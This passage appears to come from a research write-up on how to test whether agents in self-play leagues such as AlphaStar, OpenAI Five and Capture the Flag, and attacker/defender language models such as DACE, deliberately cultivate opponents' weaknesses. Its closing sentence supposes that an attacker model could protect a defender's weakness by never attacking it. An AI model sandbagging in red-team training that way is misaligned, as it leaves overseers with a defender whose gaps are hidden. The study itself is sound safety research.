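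Researchers can use AlphaStar's table of results between league players to count cycles and see roughly when one player began to beat another. Its published games against people can't reveal a sacrifice during training, because none of them are between league agents. The smaller leagues built by Huang and colleagues and by Han and colleagues show that others can recreate the training procedure. Researchers could run every test on a recreated league, but its agents would develop their own weaknesses, so the results would apply to the procedure and not to the original agents.

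OpenAI Five's matches against people have the same limitation as AlphaStar's. Researchers could use its saved versions to find when weaknesses appeared, but retraining without the adversary makes little sense when one network plays both sides. For Capture the Flag, the published ratings and family tree show when an agent's rating rose and which agents copied it. Testing for cultivation would also require the agents' checkpoints and a record of which agents played each other.

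Among the language-model experiments, DACE is a practical place to start, because Yu and colleagues have released their code and because the attacker and defender are separate models. Tava has kept the attacks and trained models private, so outsiders would have to repeat those runs to examine the attackers. DACE also stores successful attacks and keeps training the defender on them, so the attacker can't make the defender forget an attack just by no longer using it. The attacker could still protect a weakness by never attacking it.
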